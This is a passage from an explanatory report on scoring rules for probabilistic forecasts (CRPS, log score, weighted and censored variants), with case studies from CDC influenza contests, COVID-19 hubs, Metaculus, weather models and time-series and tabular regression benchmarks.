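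In their simulation, the outcomes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 overall, and a third of that variance is predictable. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part and gives the correct distribution around it. The "unconditional" forecaster always gives the overall distribution. The "extremist" knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The table shows each forecaster's average score over all 10,000 cases and over the roughly 5% with an outcome above 1.64.

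| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | Log score, all cases | CRPS, extreme cases only | Log score, extreme cases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 5.90 | 0.79 | 1.88 |

Under both scores, the extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases. Outcomes in those cases average 2.1. The perfect forecasts are centred 1.4 below that on average, because most of what makes an outcome extreme is unpredictable, while the extremist's are centred only 1.1 above it. When outcomes are highly predictable, the perfect forecaster scores best on the extreme cases as well.

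Selecting cases by their outcomes makes a proper score improper, as dividing by a reference score does, because the weight of each case then depends on what happened. If a case with outcome y has weight w(y) and the true density is g(y), forecasters get the best expected result by reporting a density proportional to w(y)g(y). Evaluating only outcomes above 1.64 therefore rewards a forecaster for always predicting an outcome above 1.64. Selecting cases by the *forecast* is safe, so one can check what happened on all the days when a forecaster gave at least a 20% chance of a storm.

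### Scores that emphasize the tails

The *threshold-weighted CRPS* emphasizes extremes without making the score improper:

$$\text{twCRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\right)^2 dz$$

The weight w(z) applies to the threshold z, not to the outcome. With a weight of 1 above 1.64 and 0 below, every case still counts, including those in which a forecaster predicted an extreme outcome that didn't happen. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, this score was 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the unconditional one and 0.575 for the extremist, so the ranking is correct again. The *censored likelihood* score adapts the log score in a similar way. For outcomes above 1.64 it uses the forecast density at the outcome, and for outcomes below 1.64 it uses only the total forecast probability of being below. It separated the perfect and unconditional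 forecasters more clearly, with scores of 0.164 and 0.204.

However, weighting doesn't make the CRPS sensitive to small probabilities. For the forecaster who declared temperatures above 22 °C impossible, a CRPS that counts only thresholds above 22 °C is still only 0.5% worse than for the correct forecast. The weights remove ordinary temperatures from the average, but the score still squares very small probabilities. The censored likelihood gives the same forecaster an infinite penalty. A weight that drops abruptly to zero also makes the score insensitive to any differences below the threshold, so Lerch and colleagues suggest a weight that rises gradually.

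Lerch and colleagues question whether weighted scores help to tell forecasts apart. They repeated an earlier experiment that compared the true distribution, a standard normal, with a Student t distribution that had the same mean and variance but heavier tails. In one-sided tests focused on the far tail, the ordinary log score detected the difference much more often than the weighted scores did. The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains why. If one of two distributions is true, the most powerful test compares their total log scores over all the data, and a weighted score discards some of that evidence. This is a strong argument for negative log-likelihood, but it depends on one forecast being exactly right. If both are imperfect, a user who cares only about floods may want the one that is better in the tail, even if the other is closer to the truth overall.

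The *continuous ranked logarithmic score* tries to combine the strengths of both scores. It replaces the Brier score at each threshold with the log score for the same yes-or-no event:

$$\text{CRLS}(F, y) = -\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \log\left|F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y > z\}\right| dz$$

This score accounts for distance, needs no density, and penalizes a 0.01% forecast for a 1% event as heavily as the log score does at that threshold. But it is infinite whenever the outcome falls outside the range of an ensemble, so it lacks one of the CRPS's main practical advantages. For a normal forecast, its penalty for a distant outcome grows roughly with the cube of the distance, making it even more sensitive to outliers than the log score. It is also measured in the unit of the outcome, so uncertain cases still dominate the average.

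### Why no average score can settle the shape of a tail

Engineers and insurers often need to know how quickly the probability of an event falls as its size grows. Statisticians summarize this with numbers such as the *extreme value index*, which is higher for heavier tails. According to *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019), no proper score, including the log score and every weighted version of the CRPS, can reliably distinguish forecasts by such numbers.

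Suppose the true distribution is G, and a forecaster reports a mixture that gives a small weight λ to some other distribution F and the rest to G. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that the expected score of this mixture exceeds the best possible score by at most

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\left[S(G, F) - S(F, F)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the divergence of G from F when F is the true distribution. If it is finite, the penalty shrinks to zero as λ does. But if F has a heavier tail than G, the mixture has the same kind of tail as F for any λ above zero, because far enough out almost all the remaining probability comes from F.

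For example, suppose we mix the correct normal temperature forecast with a Student t distribution that has the same centre, three degrees of freedom, a scale of 3 °C and a weight of one in a million. The expected log score gets worse by at most 0.000001. The forecast probability of a temperature above 45 °C becomes over 100 trillion times larger, though still only about one in a billion. The difference in average scores would be too small to detect with any realistic amount of data.

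Asking forecasters for the index itself doesn't help. Brehmer and Strokorb show that no scoring function makes the true index the unique best answer. Under mild conditions, one can't even calculate the index from a finite list of quantities that do have such a scoring function. The variance has no such scoring function either, but one can calculate it from two quantities that do, the mean and the mean of the squared outcome.

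These results concern the limit of ever more extreme events. Evaluators can still use a proper score to compare forecasts of a specific event, such as a river rising above a particular flood wall, although Landsgesell and colleagues caution that this can require large samples. They can also check calibration in the tail separately. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) notes that forecasts can pass the usual calibration checks and still be miscalibrated in the tail. It proposes adding a penalty for tail miscalibration to the score a model minimizes in training.

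### When the outcome is only partly known

The survival-CRPS, one of the adapted scores that Rindt and colleagues found to be improper, fails because of *censored* cases, in which researchers know only that a patient survived at least until a certain date.

Suppose 30% of patients die in the first year and another 20% in the second, so the true chance of death within two years is 50%. Researchers follow 100 patients, a randomly chosen half for two years and the rest for one. They see 40 deaths, 30 in the first year and 10 in the second. Another 25 patients survive two years, and the remaining 35 are alive when their follow-up ends after one.

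At the two-year threshold, the survival-CRPS leaves out those 35 patients because nobody knows whether they survived. It keeps the patients from the same group who died in the first year, so deaths are overrepresented. Of the 65 patients who remain, 40 died, so the forecast with the best expected score at this threshold is a 62% chance of death instead of 50%.

The log-likelihood for censored data avoids this by scoring the forecast probability of what the researchers observed. For someone who died, it uses the forecast density at the time of death. For someone who left the study alive after one year, it uses the forecast probability of surviving at least one year. In the example, the correct forecast, with a 30% chance of death in the first year and 20% in the second, gets the best expected score. The method works as long as the reason for leaving the study is unrelated to the patient's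 risk, given what the forecaster knows.

If researchers know in advance how long they will follow each patient, they can also repair the CRPS by stopping each patient's integral at that limit, even if the patient dies earlier. Only the 50 patients with two years of follow-up then count at the two-year threshold. Of these, 25 died, so the best forecast is again 50%. This is a threshold-weighted CRPS with a different cut-off for each patient. It is proper, but it ignores the other group's first-year deaths when scoring the two-year forecast, and it can't be used if nobody knows how long the patients who died would have stayed in the study. Waghmare and Ziegel also mention proper versions of the Brier and ranked probability scores that Yanagisawa proposed for survival data in 2023.

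## Which scores do forecasting agencies and tournaments use, and what did changing them show?

Most organisations that score forecasts of quantities use the CRPS or a quantile version of it, mainly because they receive forecasts as ensembles or quantiles, which have no density. The forecasting website Metaculus uses the log score, and the Brier score is common for yes-or-no questions. The US influenza contests are the most instructive case because their organisers changed the score several times, once after a public dispute about whether it was proper.

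### The influenza contests

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs FluSight, in which research teams forecast the influenza season week by week. The main quantity used to be the percentage of outpatient visits that were for influenza-like illness. Teams forecast it one to four weeks ahead, along with the week the season would begin and the week and height of its peak. They divided the possible outcomes into bins and gave each bin a probability. The bins were one week wide for dates and 0.1 percentage points wide for illness.

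The organisers judged the 2013–14 forecasts qualitatively. They introduced the log score in 2014–15 and modified it before the next season, according to *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*. The modification gave teams credit for near misses. CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, which sets out the rules for one early season, gives the example of a team that assigns 20% to week 44, 30% to week 45 and 10% to week 46 as the start of the season. If the season starts in week 45, the CDC credits the team with all 60%, so its log score is 0.51 instead of 1.20. (The CDC left out the minus sign, so its scores were negative and higher was better.) A team received a penalty of 10 if it missed a week or if it gave the outcome no probability, which would otherwise have made the penalty infinite.

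In later seasons the CDC widened the window for illness percentages to five bins on either side, so a forecast within half a percentage point counted as correct. For dates, it stayed at one week on either side. If p is the list of probabilities, y the bin with the outcome and d the number of neighbours on each side, the score is

$$-\log \sum_{i=-d}^{d} p_{y+i}$$

The organisers chose this *multibin log score* because, they argued, it measured accuracy that mattered in practice and was less sensitive to later corrections of the data. A correction from 3.1% to 3.2% moves the outcome into a different bin, which can change an ordinary log score considerably but barely affects a sum over eleven bins.

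### Why credit for neighbouring bins rewards false certainty

*An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2019) uses forecasts of the peak week to show that the multibin score is improper. The table lists four possible beliefs, the report with the best expected score under each, and the expected scores of that report and the honest one.

| Belief for weeks 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 | Best report | Score if honest | Score of best report |
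|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 33, 33, 33, 0% | 100% on week 4 | 0.270 | 0 |
| 8, 25, 33, 25, 8% | 25% on week 3, 50% on week 4, 25% on week 5 | 0.447 | 0.375 |
| 17, 17, 33, 17, 17% | 50% on week 3, 50% on week 5 | 0.637 | 0.462 |
| 60, 20, 12.5, 5, 2.5% | 91% on week 3, 9% on week 5 | 0.417 | 0.256 |

In the first case, a forecaster who is unsure which of three weeks is right gets a perfect score by claiming certainty about the middle one. In the third, the best report gives no probability to week 4, even though the forecaster thinks it is the most likely week. In the last, the forecaster should name week 3 even though they think week 2 is more likely.

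Bracher explains this using a blurred copy of the forecast, in which each bin's probability is the average over the bin and its neighbours. Apart from a constant, the multibin score is the ordinary log score of this copy. The log score is proper, so a forecaster does best when the blurred copy matches their belief, which requires submitting a forecast sharper than their belief.

The CRPS also gives credit for near misses, but it doesn't reward false certainty. Honestly reporting the first belief in the table gives an expected CRPS of 0.44 weeks, while claiming to be certain of week 4 gives a worse one, 0.67 weeks.

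The limit of 10 is also improper, as any limit is, but for a yes-or-no event it matters only when the chance is below about 0.012%. The early rules applied the penalty of 10 only to a probability of exactly zero. A team that gave the actual outcome one chance in a million therefore received a penalty of 13.8, and would have done better to call that outcome impossible.

To find out how much a team could gain in practice, Bracher took the national forecasts that Los Alamos National Laboratory submitted in 2016/17. For each forecast, he computed the report with the best expected score, assuming the original forecast was the team's true belief. He then scored both versions against what happened.

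| Target | Original forecasts | Adjusted forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Illness, 1 week ahead | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Illness, 2 weeks ahead | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Illness, 3 weeks ahead | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Illness, 4 weeks ahead | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Week of onset | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Week of peak | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Height of peak | 0.62 | 0.59 |

The adjusted forecasts scored better on all seven targets. The largest gain was 0.11, which means the probability counted by the score was about 12% higher in a typical week. But the adjusted forecasts of illness were rows of spikes with gaps between them, which would be of little use to a health official.

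These figures cover one team in one season, and Bracher did not recalculate the contest's ranking, so they don't show whether hedging would have changed a team's place. Bracher strongly doubted that anyone had deliberately gamed the score. The greater risk was that teams would do it by accident, because forecasters often tune a model by testing many versions on held-out data and keeping the one with the best score. With an improper score, this can favour overconfident versions without anyone noticing. At least one group guarded against this. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* reports both scores but uses the ordinary log score to choose its ensemble weights, partly because that score is proper.

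Bracher recommended going back to the ordinary log score and reporting a more easily interpreted measure alongside it. Reich and colleagues replied for the organisers, discussing how useful different scores are in public health, where officials must be able to interpret the results. According to *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units*, this exchange led the CDC to change its score from the 2019–20 season, so that only the bin containing the outcome counted. The CDC kept the limit of 10, according to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*.

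The fixed bins had also made seasons hard to compare. Scores tended to be worse in severe seasons, when illness percentages were high. A window of half a percentage point on either side is easier to hit when the peak is 2% than when it is 7%. The study of small geographic units therefore rescaled its local data before scoring, so that every series peaked in the same bin as the CDC's figures for the surrounding region.

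### The COVID-19 hubs and the move to quantiles

The COVID-19 forecast hubs began to collect forecasts in 2020. The hubs in the United States, Germany and Poland, and Europe asked for quantiles, which take up little space and work at any scale. Bins were impractical because weekly deaths could be in single figures in one state and in the thousands nationally, and nobody knew how high they would go. Samples were possible, but a team needs many of them to describe the tails accurately.

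That decision largely settled the choice of score, because quantiles alone do not determine a log score. Several hubs used the scoringutils software that Bosse and colleagues describe. For quantile forecasts, it offers the weighted interval score (WIS) but no log score. Apart from this practical constraint, the log score is less robust because it severely penalizes an occasional misguided forecast, as Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*.

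The WIS and the log score can rank two forecasts in opposite orders. In an example from the paper that proposed the WIS for epidemics, two teams forecast a count that turns out to be 190. Team F's distribution has a mean of 60 and a long upper tail, and team G's has a mean of 80 and a shorter tail.

| | Log score | WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Team F | 9.37 | 105.3 |
| Team G | 9.70 | 88.9 |

F scores better on the log score because it gave 190 a slightly higher probability, although both probabilities were below one in 10,000. G scores better on the WIS because its quantiles were closer to 190. The WIS values come from *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022), which replaced two miscalculated figures. G's forecast would have been less misleading for planning hospital beds, but neither team gave any useful warning of a count as high as 190.

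FluSight followed the hubs in adopting the WIS, and for the 2021–22 season it changed its main target to weekly hospital admissions. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) uses the WIS and interval coverage. Six of 23 models beat a simple baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second. The combined forecast of all the teams ranked second in the first season and fifth in the second. Because the target, format and score all changed together, comparing these results with earlier seasons can't show how the new score affected the rankings. The best evidence for that is still Buchweitz and colleagues' comparison of COVID-19 forecasters, in which the log score favoured wide forecasts and the CRPS narrow ones.

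Forecasters also use the WIS for other diseases. *Multi-model approach to understand and predict past and future dengue epidemic dynamics* uses it but warns that a model can get a reasonably good WIS over short horizons by repeating recent values, which is of little use to a health department. The paper therefore also reports each model's WIS relative to those of other models.

### Counts or logarithms of counts?

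Large counts dominate an average WIS or CRPS. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues propose scoring forecasts of log(count + 1) instead. If an epidemic grows at a constant rate r, c cases become c·eʳᵗ after t weeks. The error in the logarithm of the count is then t times the error in the growth rate, so the score measures how well a team predicted that rate. Taking logarithms also keeps the expected score roughly independent of the size of the count when the standard deviation of the outcomes is proportional to their mean.

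Suppose a team misses the start of a wave and forecasts 100 cases when 200 occur. Later it misses the downturn and forecasts 1,000 when 500 occur. The second error is five times as large as the first on the raw scale (500 compared with 100), but the two are the same size on the log scale (about 0.69).

Bosse and colleagues rescored forecasts from the European COVID-19 hub in this way, changing the scale but keeping the same scoring rule. The models' rankings changed, whether the results were grouped by date, country or type of target. Missed upswings counted for more and missed downturns for less. A hospital manager may prefer raw counts because each extra patient needs a bed, while someone deciding when to introduce restrictions may care more about the growth rate.

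### Weather centres and AI weather models

Weather centres use the CRPS because their forecasts are ensembles, which the log score can't evaluate without smoothing them into a density. The CRPS also lets a centre compare its ensemble with a single high-resolution run.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts bases one of its headline measures on the CRPS. It tracks how many days ahead its ensemble's average CRPS still beats that of a climatological forecast by at least 25%, for temperatures about 1.5 km up in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. A number of days is easier to explain to governments than an average score.

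AI weather models are also evaluated with the CRPS. Google DeepMind's GenCast had a better CRPS than the European Centre's ensemble on about 97% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. Unlike some later models, GenCast was not trained to minimise the CRPS directly, so its advantage did not come from training on the score used to evaluate it.

An average CRPS is a poor measure of how well a model forecasts rare events, so GenCast's developers tested its forecasts of extreme heat, cold and wind separately. They measured how much money the forecasts would save users who must decide whether to pay for protection, across a range of protection costs and potential losses.

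### Time-series benchmarks

GIFT-Eval and fev-bench are widely used to compare pretrained models for general time series, with data ranging from electricity use to shop sales. The models produce quantiles, samples or densities. Both benchmarks use a quantile loss, mainly for convenience, because almost any model can supply quantiles.

GIFT-Eval, which Salesforce released in 2024, reports a column called CRPS. It is an approximation from nine quantiles, at levels from 10% to 90%. For each level, the benchmark adds up the quantile losses over a dataset, doubles the total and divides it by the sum of the outcomes' absolute values:

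$$\frac{2\sum_i \text{QL}_\tau(i)}{\sum_i |y_i|}$$

It then averages over the nine levels. The division removes the unit, so scores for megawatts and for numbers of shoes sold can be compared. The benchmark next divides each model's result by that of a *seasonal naive* forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle, such as the same hour yesterday, and takes the geometric mean of these ratios over all tasks.

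fev-bench, which researchers at Amazon released in 2025, has 100 tasks and calls its measure a scaled quantile loss, which is a more accurate name. It divides each series' loss by the average error that a seasonal naive forecast made on that series in the past. This divisor is known before the outcomes are, so it can't make the score improper, whereas GIFT-Eval's depends on the outcomes. In a large dataset the difference should be small, because a single outcome hardly changes the sum. fev-bench also compares models with the seasonal naive forecast by a geometric mean, and it reports how often each model beats the others.

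With a geometric mean across tasks, halving the loss on one task exactly offsets doubling it on another, however different the sizes of the losses. Within a GIFT-Eval dataset, though, series with large values still dominate the sum. The nine quantile levels also leave out both tails. A model's "CRPS" on such a benchmark is therefore comparable only with other results from the same benchmark.

### A case from finance

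In finance, data format seldom determines which score to use, because the standard volatility models produce densities and both scores are easy to calculate. In 2017, Opschoor, van Dijk and van der Wel compared ways of combining several such models. They forecast daily returns on four stock indexes in the United States, Britain and Japan between 2000 and 2013, and chose each model's weight by optimising the log score, the CRPS or the censored likelihood, a version of the log score that concentrates on one region of the distribution.

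For forecasting large losses, weights from the censored likelihood did significantly better than weights from the CRPS, weights from the ordinary log score, or equal weights. They also improved estimates of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one day in a hundred. This fits the earlier finding that even a CRPS weighted towards the tail responds weakly to small probabilities. The censored likelihood was chosen on principle, because risk managers care about the probability of rare losses.

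### Why Metaculus kept the log score

Metaculus asks its users for a full density on questions such as the date of an event or the size of a budget. Each question has a range of values, which the site rescales to a length of 1. If f is the forecast density on that scale and y is the outcome, the log score is ln f(y), with higher scores better. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the formula for the version that users see, called the Baseline score:

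$$100 \times \frac{\ln f(y) - \ln b}{2}$$

Here b is the density of an uninformative forecast. It is 1 if the outcome has to lie within the range, 0.95 if it could lie beyond one end, and 0.9 if it could lie beyond either end. Metaculus chose the division by 2, which has no theoretical basis, so that scores on numerical questions would have about the same average as those on yes-or-no questions.

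The site avoids infinite penalties by adding a uniform density of 0.01 to every forecast, and it limits how sharp a forecast can be. Densities therefore lie between 0.01 and about 35, and Baseline scores between −230 and +183. An outcome beyond the end of the range has no density, so the site scores the probability the forecaster gave to outcomes beyond that end. For questions with whole-number answers, it scores the probability given to the correct answer, which prevents the narrow spikes that spoiled the Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge.

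To illustrate the lower limit, suppose a question asks for tomorrow's temperature, with a range from 0 to 40 °C. The reading is 18 °C, and two forecasts centred on 15 °C have standard deviations of 3 °C and 0.5 °C. The first gets a Baseline score of about +59. The second would get −727 from its density alone, but the added 0.01 raises this to −230. A serious error still lowers a forecaster's total a lot, but it can no longer outweigh a dozen good forecasts. In effect, Metaculus mixes a little of a very wide distribution into each user's forecast. A user who had already allowed for surprises would have a small incentive to submit a slightly sharper forecast to compensate.

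Metaculus says it prefers the log score to the Brier score because the log score is more sensitive when probabilities are below 10% or above 90%, and one of the site's main aims is to forecast unlikely but consequential events. For numerical questions, it also considered scores like the CRPS, which evaluate the whole distribution. In a survey, many users thought it odd that the log score gives no credit for being near the outcome, but many also found whole-distribution scores unintuitive for forecasts with two peaks. Opinion was fairly evenly split, so Metaculus kept the log score.

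Users also compete on the *Peer score*, which is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average of everyone else's on the same question. In tournaments, each person with a positive total receives a share of the prize money proportional to the square of their total Peer score. Metaculus calls this rule "essentially proper" when there are many independent questions. The number of questions matters because the expected square of a total is the square of its mean plus its variance, so taking risks raises the expected prize. With n similar questions, however, the squared mean grows with n² and the variance only with n, so skill matters more as the tournament gets longer.

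Metaculus staff have also used the CRPS for research, comparing two ways of combining users' forecasts on 88 resolved numerical questions about AI. The Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to users with good records, then makes the result more extreme to correct for excessive caution.

| | CRPS (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
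|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.096 | 0.969 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.103 | 0.842 |

Both scores favour the Community Prediction over the version that made its forecasts more extreme. One analyst described them as roughly on par under the CRPS but saw a clearer difference under the log score. The explanation was that the community had been overconfident on the worst questions, so making its forecasts more extreme added to the error. The CRPS on the rescaled range can't exceed 1, so it changed little when an already bad forecast got worse, while the log score changed noticeably.

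The same analyst thought the log score has better theoretical properties but probably adds noise in practice. With 88 questions, noise is a concern because a handful of overconfident forecasts can account for most of the difference.

The analysis also found that forecasters did better on numerical questions than on yes-or-no ones, since the Community Prediction's CRPS of 0.096 is lower than its Brier score of 0.207. But on a range of length 1, the CRPS is the average Brier score over all thresholds, and thresholds far from the plausible values are easy, which lowers the average. It is fairer to compare each score with that of an uninformed forecast. Spreading probability evenly over the range gave a CRPS of 0.172, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question gives a Brier score of 0.25. The community improved on these by 44% and 17%, which still supports the conclusion.

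### Yes-or-no questions

Young notes in *Scoring Rules* that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score and compares each forecaster with the community. The CRPS reduces to the Brier score when the outcome can only be 0 or 1, so this choice is closer to the CRPS than to the log score. The site probably chose it partly for convenience, since the Brier score has an upper limit and works with forecasts of 0% and 100%. Metaculus, by contrast, has to restrict its users to forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

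A website that scores each forecast with a proper rule can still reward dishonest forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that the overall rule on Good Judgment Open was improper, and that a forecaster could gain a lot by reporting a much higher probability than they believed. The site used the Brier score, which is proper, so the problem came from how it combined scores over time and across questions.

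Metaculus gives an example of how this can happen when a question closes early. Alex has a performance review this week, with a 20% chance of failing it and being fired at once. If Alex passes, there is a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecast of being fired this year is therefore 24% this week and 5% afterwards if Alex passes. A site might average the daily scores only over the days the question was open. This week's forecast would then make up the entire score if Alex fails the review, but only 1/52 of it if Alex passes. A forecaster who says 99% this week and 5% afterwards can expect a Brier score of 0.05, compared with 0.15 for the honest forecaster (lower is better). The log score has the same problem. Metaculus solves it by always averaging over the full planned period and counting the days after an early close as zero.

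When forecasters choose their own questions, they can also improve their average Brier score by skipping hard ones. Sempere and Lawsen show that this holds even if they know the exact probabilities. A forecaster with an average of 0.16 should avoid every question with a true probability between 20% and 80%, because the expected score of an honest answer there is above 0.16. Any forecast between 40% and 60% will make the average worse whatever happens.

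Scoring people relative to the community reduces this problem but rewards copying. Suppose two people forecast 40% and 80%, and a third, who knows nothing about the question, enters their average, 60%. The third person's Brier score is 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, while the other two average 0.20 and 0.40. The copier scores 0.04 better either way. If a site adds up these relative scores, people have a reason to copy the average on every question, and Sempere and Lawsen worry that copying makes the community's forecast slower to respond to news.

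ForecastBench, which compares language models with human forecasters, also uses the Brier score. Its questions have yes-or-no answers, and its ranking adjusts for their difficulty because participants have not all answered the same ones. Metaculus also runs tournaments for AI forecasters, but ranks them by Peer scores, which are based on the log score. A model that is often right but occasionally gives 1% to something that happens will tend to do better on ForecastBench than in a Metaculus tournament. The Brier penalty for that error is 0.98, less than four times the 0.25 for answering 50%. The log score penalty is 4.6, more than six times the 0.69 for answering 50%.

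## Do models rank differently under different scores in regression benchmarks?

Models do rank differently under different scores, but usually only by a few places. In recent benchmarks on tabular data, mostly the same models lead under the CRPS, density-based scores and even squared error, and the choice of score mainly changes their order. Some larger shifts occur because converting a model's forecasts into densities can worsen its log score without changing its CRPS.

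### The UCI tests

For several years, researchers tested neural networks' uncertainty estimates on about ten small regression datasets, most of them from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) repository, with outcomes such as concrete strength, the heating needs of buildings and wine ratings. Hernández-Lobato and Adams established the test in 2015 with a paper on Bayesian neural networks, which treat a network's weights as uncertain. Gal and Ghahramani then used it for *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network and treats the variation between runs as uncertainty. In 2017 Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell used it for *deep ensembles*, which combine several separately trained networks. All three papers reported the root mean squared error and the log-likelihood.

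The two measures often disagreed. On the building energy data, the deep ensemble had a larger error than dropout (2.09 compared with 1.66) but a much better negative log-likelihood (1.38 compared with 1.99). A short calculation suggests why. If a normal forecast has the same standard deviation for every case and a root mean squared error of r, its average negative log-likelihood can't be lower than

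$$\log r + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e) \approx \log r + 1.42$$

That limit is about 1.93 for dropout, which assumed constant noise and came close to it. For the ensemble it is 2.16, so the ensemble could score 1.38 only because its networks predicted a different variance for each building. The comparison therefore mixed the benefit of combining networks with the benefit of letting the variance change from case to case.

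Unequal training was another problem, and it would have distorted the results under any score. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal showed in 2018 that papers had often trained their own method until it stopped improving but compared it with dropout networks trained for a fixed number of steps. Given the same training, dropout matched or beat several methods that had been presented as improvements on it.

*Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) notes that computing the log-likelihood for regression requires assuming a distribution, and chooses the normal because it is simple and there was no argument for another. The log-likelihood in these tests therefore depends only on each forecast's mean and variance, like the Dawid–Sebastiani score. Researchers who instead allow any density face the rounding problem described earlier, because the wine ratings are whole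 numbers.

Small datasets also make rankings noisier. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) repeated comparisons of this kind on 50 random draws of the data and measured how well the rankings by CRPS and by interval score agreed. Agreement improved with more training data but never became perfect. The amount of data could also change which method did better under a single score. On the energy data with 100 training cases, conformal prediction (which sets the width of intervals from errors on held-out cases) had an estimated 6% probability of a better CRPS than a single ordinary network. With 200 training cases, the estimate was 92%.

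*A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) studies how a benchmark run with a single random seed can mislead. The problem shows up most clearly under the CRPS, less clearly under the interval score, and inconsistently under negative log-likelihood. The paper concludes that negative log-likelihood is a less reliable basis for its diagnostic, which detects unstable results. This finding doesn't show which score picks the better model.

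### ScoringBench

ScoringBench avoids several of these problems by using many more datasets and treating every model alike. Landsgesell and colleagues gathered 101 datasets from public collections, after removing duplicates and any dataset with fewer than four distinct outcomes. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests a model on each part after fitting it to the other four. Each training set had at most 2,400 rows and each test set at most 600.

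The results from 8 September 2026 cover 51 models, 20 of which are versions of one TabPFN model fine-tuned on different scores. The benchmark converts every forecast to a histogram, so it can calculate the scores exactly.

Landsgesell and colleagues rank the models in two ways. The first ranks them from 1 to 51 on each dataset and averages the ranks. This is robust to extreme scores, but a narrow win counts as much as a large one. The second preserves the size of the differences by expressing each model's score as the number of standard deviations above or below the models' average on that dataset, and averaging the results. The two methods give almost the same order, with an average correlation of about 0.97 across the measures.

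The table shows the average ranks of some of the models, with lower ranks better.

| Model | CRPS | 90% interval score | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExaOneTabular | 8.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| TabPFN v3 | 8.7 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| TabICLv2 | 14.1 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| TabPFN v2.6 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 18.1 |
| TabICLv2 with a conformal wrapper | 32.0 | 33.7 | 23.2 |
| CatBoost (quantiles) | 36.6 | 40.9 | 33.7 |
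| NGBoost (normal) | 39.8 | 36.7 | 37.9 |
| Forest diffusion | 41.4 | 45.8 | 35.5 |

ExaOneTabular and TabPFN v3, both pretrained, are nearly tied under the CRPS. A TabPFN model fine-tuned on the continuous ranked logarithmic score comes third, with an average rank of 11.1. The top four models are the same, in the same order, under all three measures.

The order changes further down the table. CatBoost and NGBoost both build decision trees, CatBoost to predict quantiles and NGBoost to predict a normal distribution. CatBoost does better under the CRPS and the squared error, but NGBoost does better under the interval score. Forest diffusion is 34th of the 51 models under the squared error, 41st under the CRPS and 50th under the interval score, so its means rank better than its intervals.

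The CRPS, interval-score and squared-error leaderboards are very similar overall. The CRPS ranking has a rank correlation of 0.97 with the interval-score ranking and 0.98 with the squared-error ranking. Much of this agreement comes from a wide gap between two groups of models. The 28 pretrained models without a conformal wrapper fill the first 28 places on all three leaderboards. Among the other 23 models, the correlation between the CRPS and interval-score rankings is 0.84. The choice between a pretrained model and gradient-boosted trees would be the same under any of these measures, but the choice among tree-based methods might differ.

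### Which differences are large enough to matter?

Many of the shifts are too small to be statistically significant. Landsgesell and colleagues use the Nemenyi test, which requires two average ranks to differ by at least

$$q\,\sqrt{\frac{M(M+1)}{6D}}$$

for M models and D datasets, where q is about 4.0 for 51 models at the 5% level. With 101 datasets, the required gap is about 8.4 ranks. Under the CRPS, the test therefore can't separate ExaOneTabular from any of the next 21 models. The reversal between CatBoost and NGBoost involves gaps of 3.2 and 4.2 ranks, so neither score shows a significant difference between them.

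The score can still affect whether a difference is significant. The conformal wrapper is meant to improve coverage by adjusting TabICLv2's forecasts using the model's errors on held-out data. It worsens the average rank by 17.9 under the CRPS and 21.1 under the interval score, both far more than the gap required for significance, but by only 7.3 under squared error, which is not significant.

ScoringBench also reports an effect size for each model, which is the difference between its scores and the leader's, divided by their spread across datasets. The fine-tuned TabPFN variants differ from the leader by a "negligible" amount on this scale, but so does a standard XGBoost model, whose median CRPS is 0.475 compared with the leader's 0.378. The scale is insensitive because the 101 datasets have different units and difficulties, so scores vary much more across datasets than between models on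 any one dataset. Landsgesell and colleagues acknowledge that they calculate this effect size from unstandardised scores. The standardised ranking is a better guide to how far apart two models are.

Landsgesell and colleagues reran the benchmark with each dataset capped at 1,000, 2,000 and 8,000 rows as well as the usual 3,000, and the model rankings were highly correlated across these caps. They warn that such small datasets may favour pretrained models over methods that improve with more data.

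### Weighted and density-based scores

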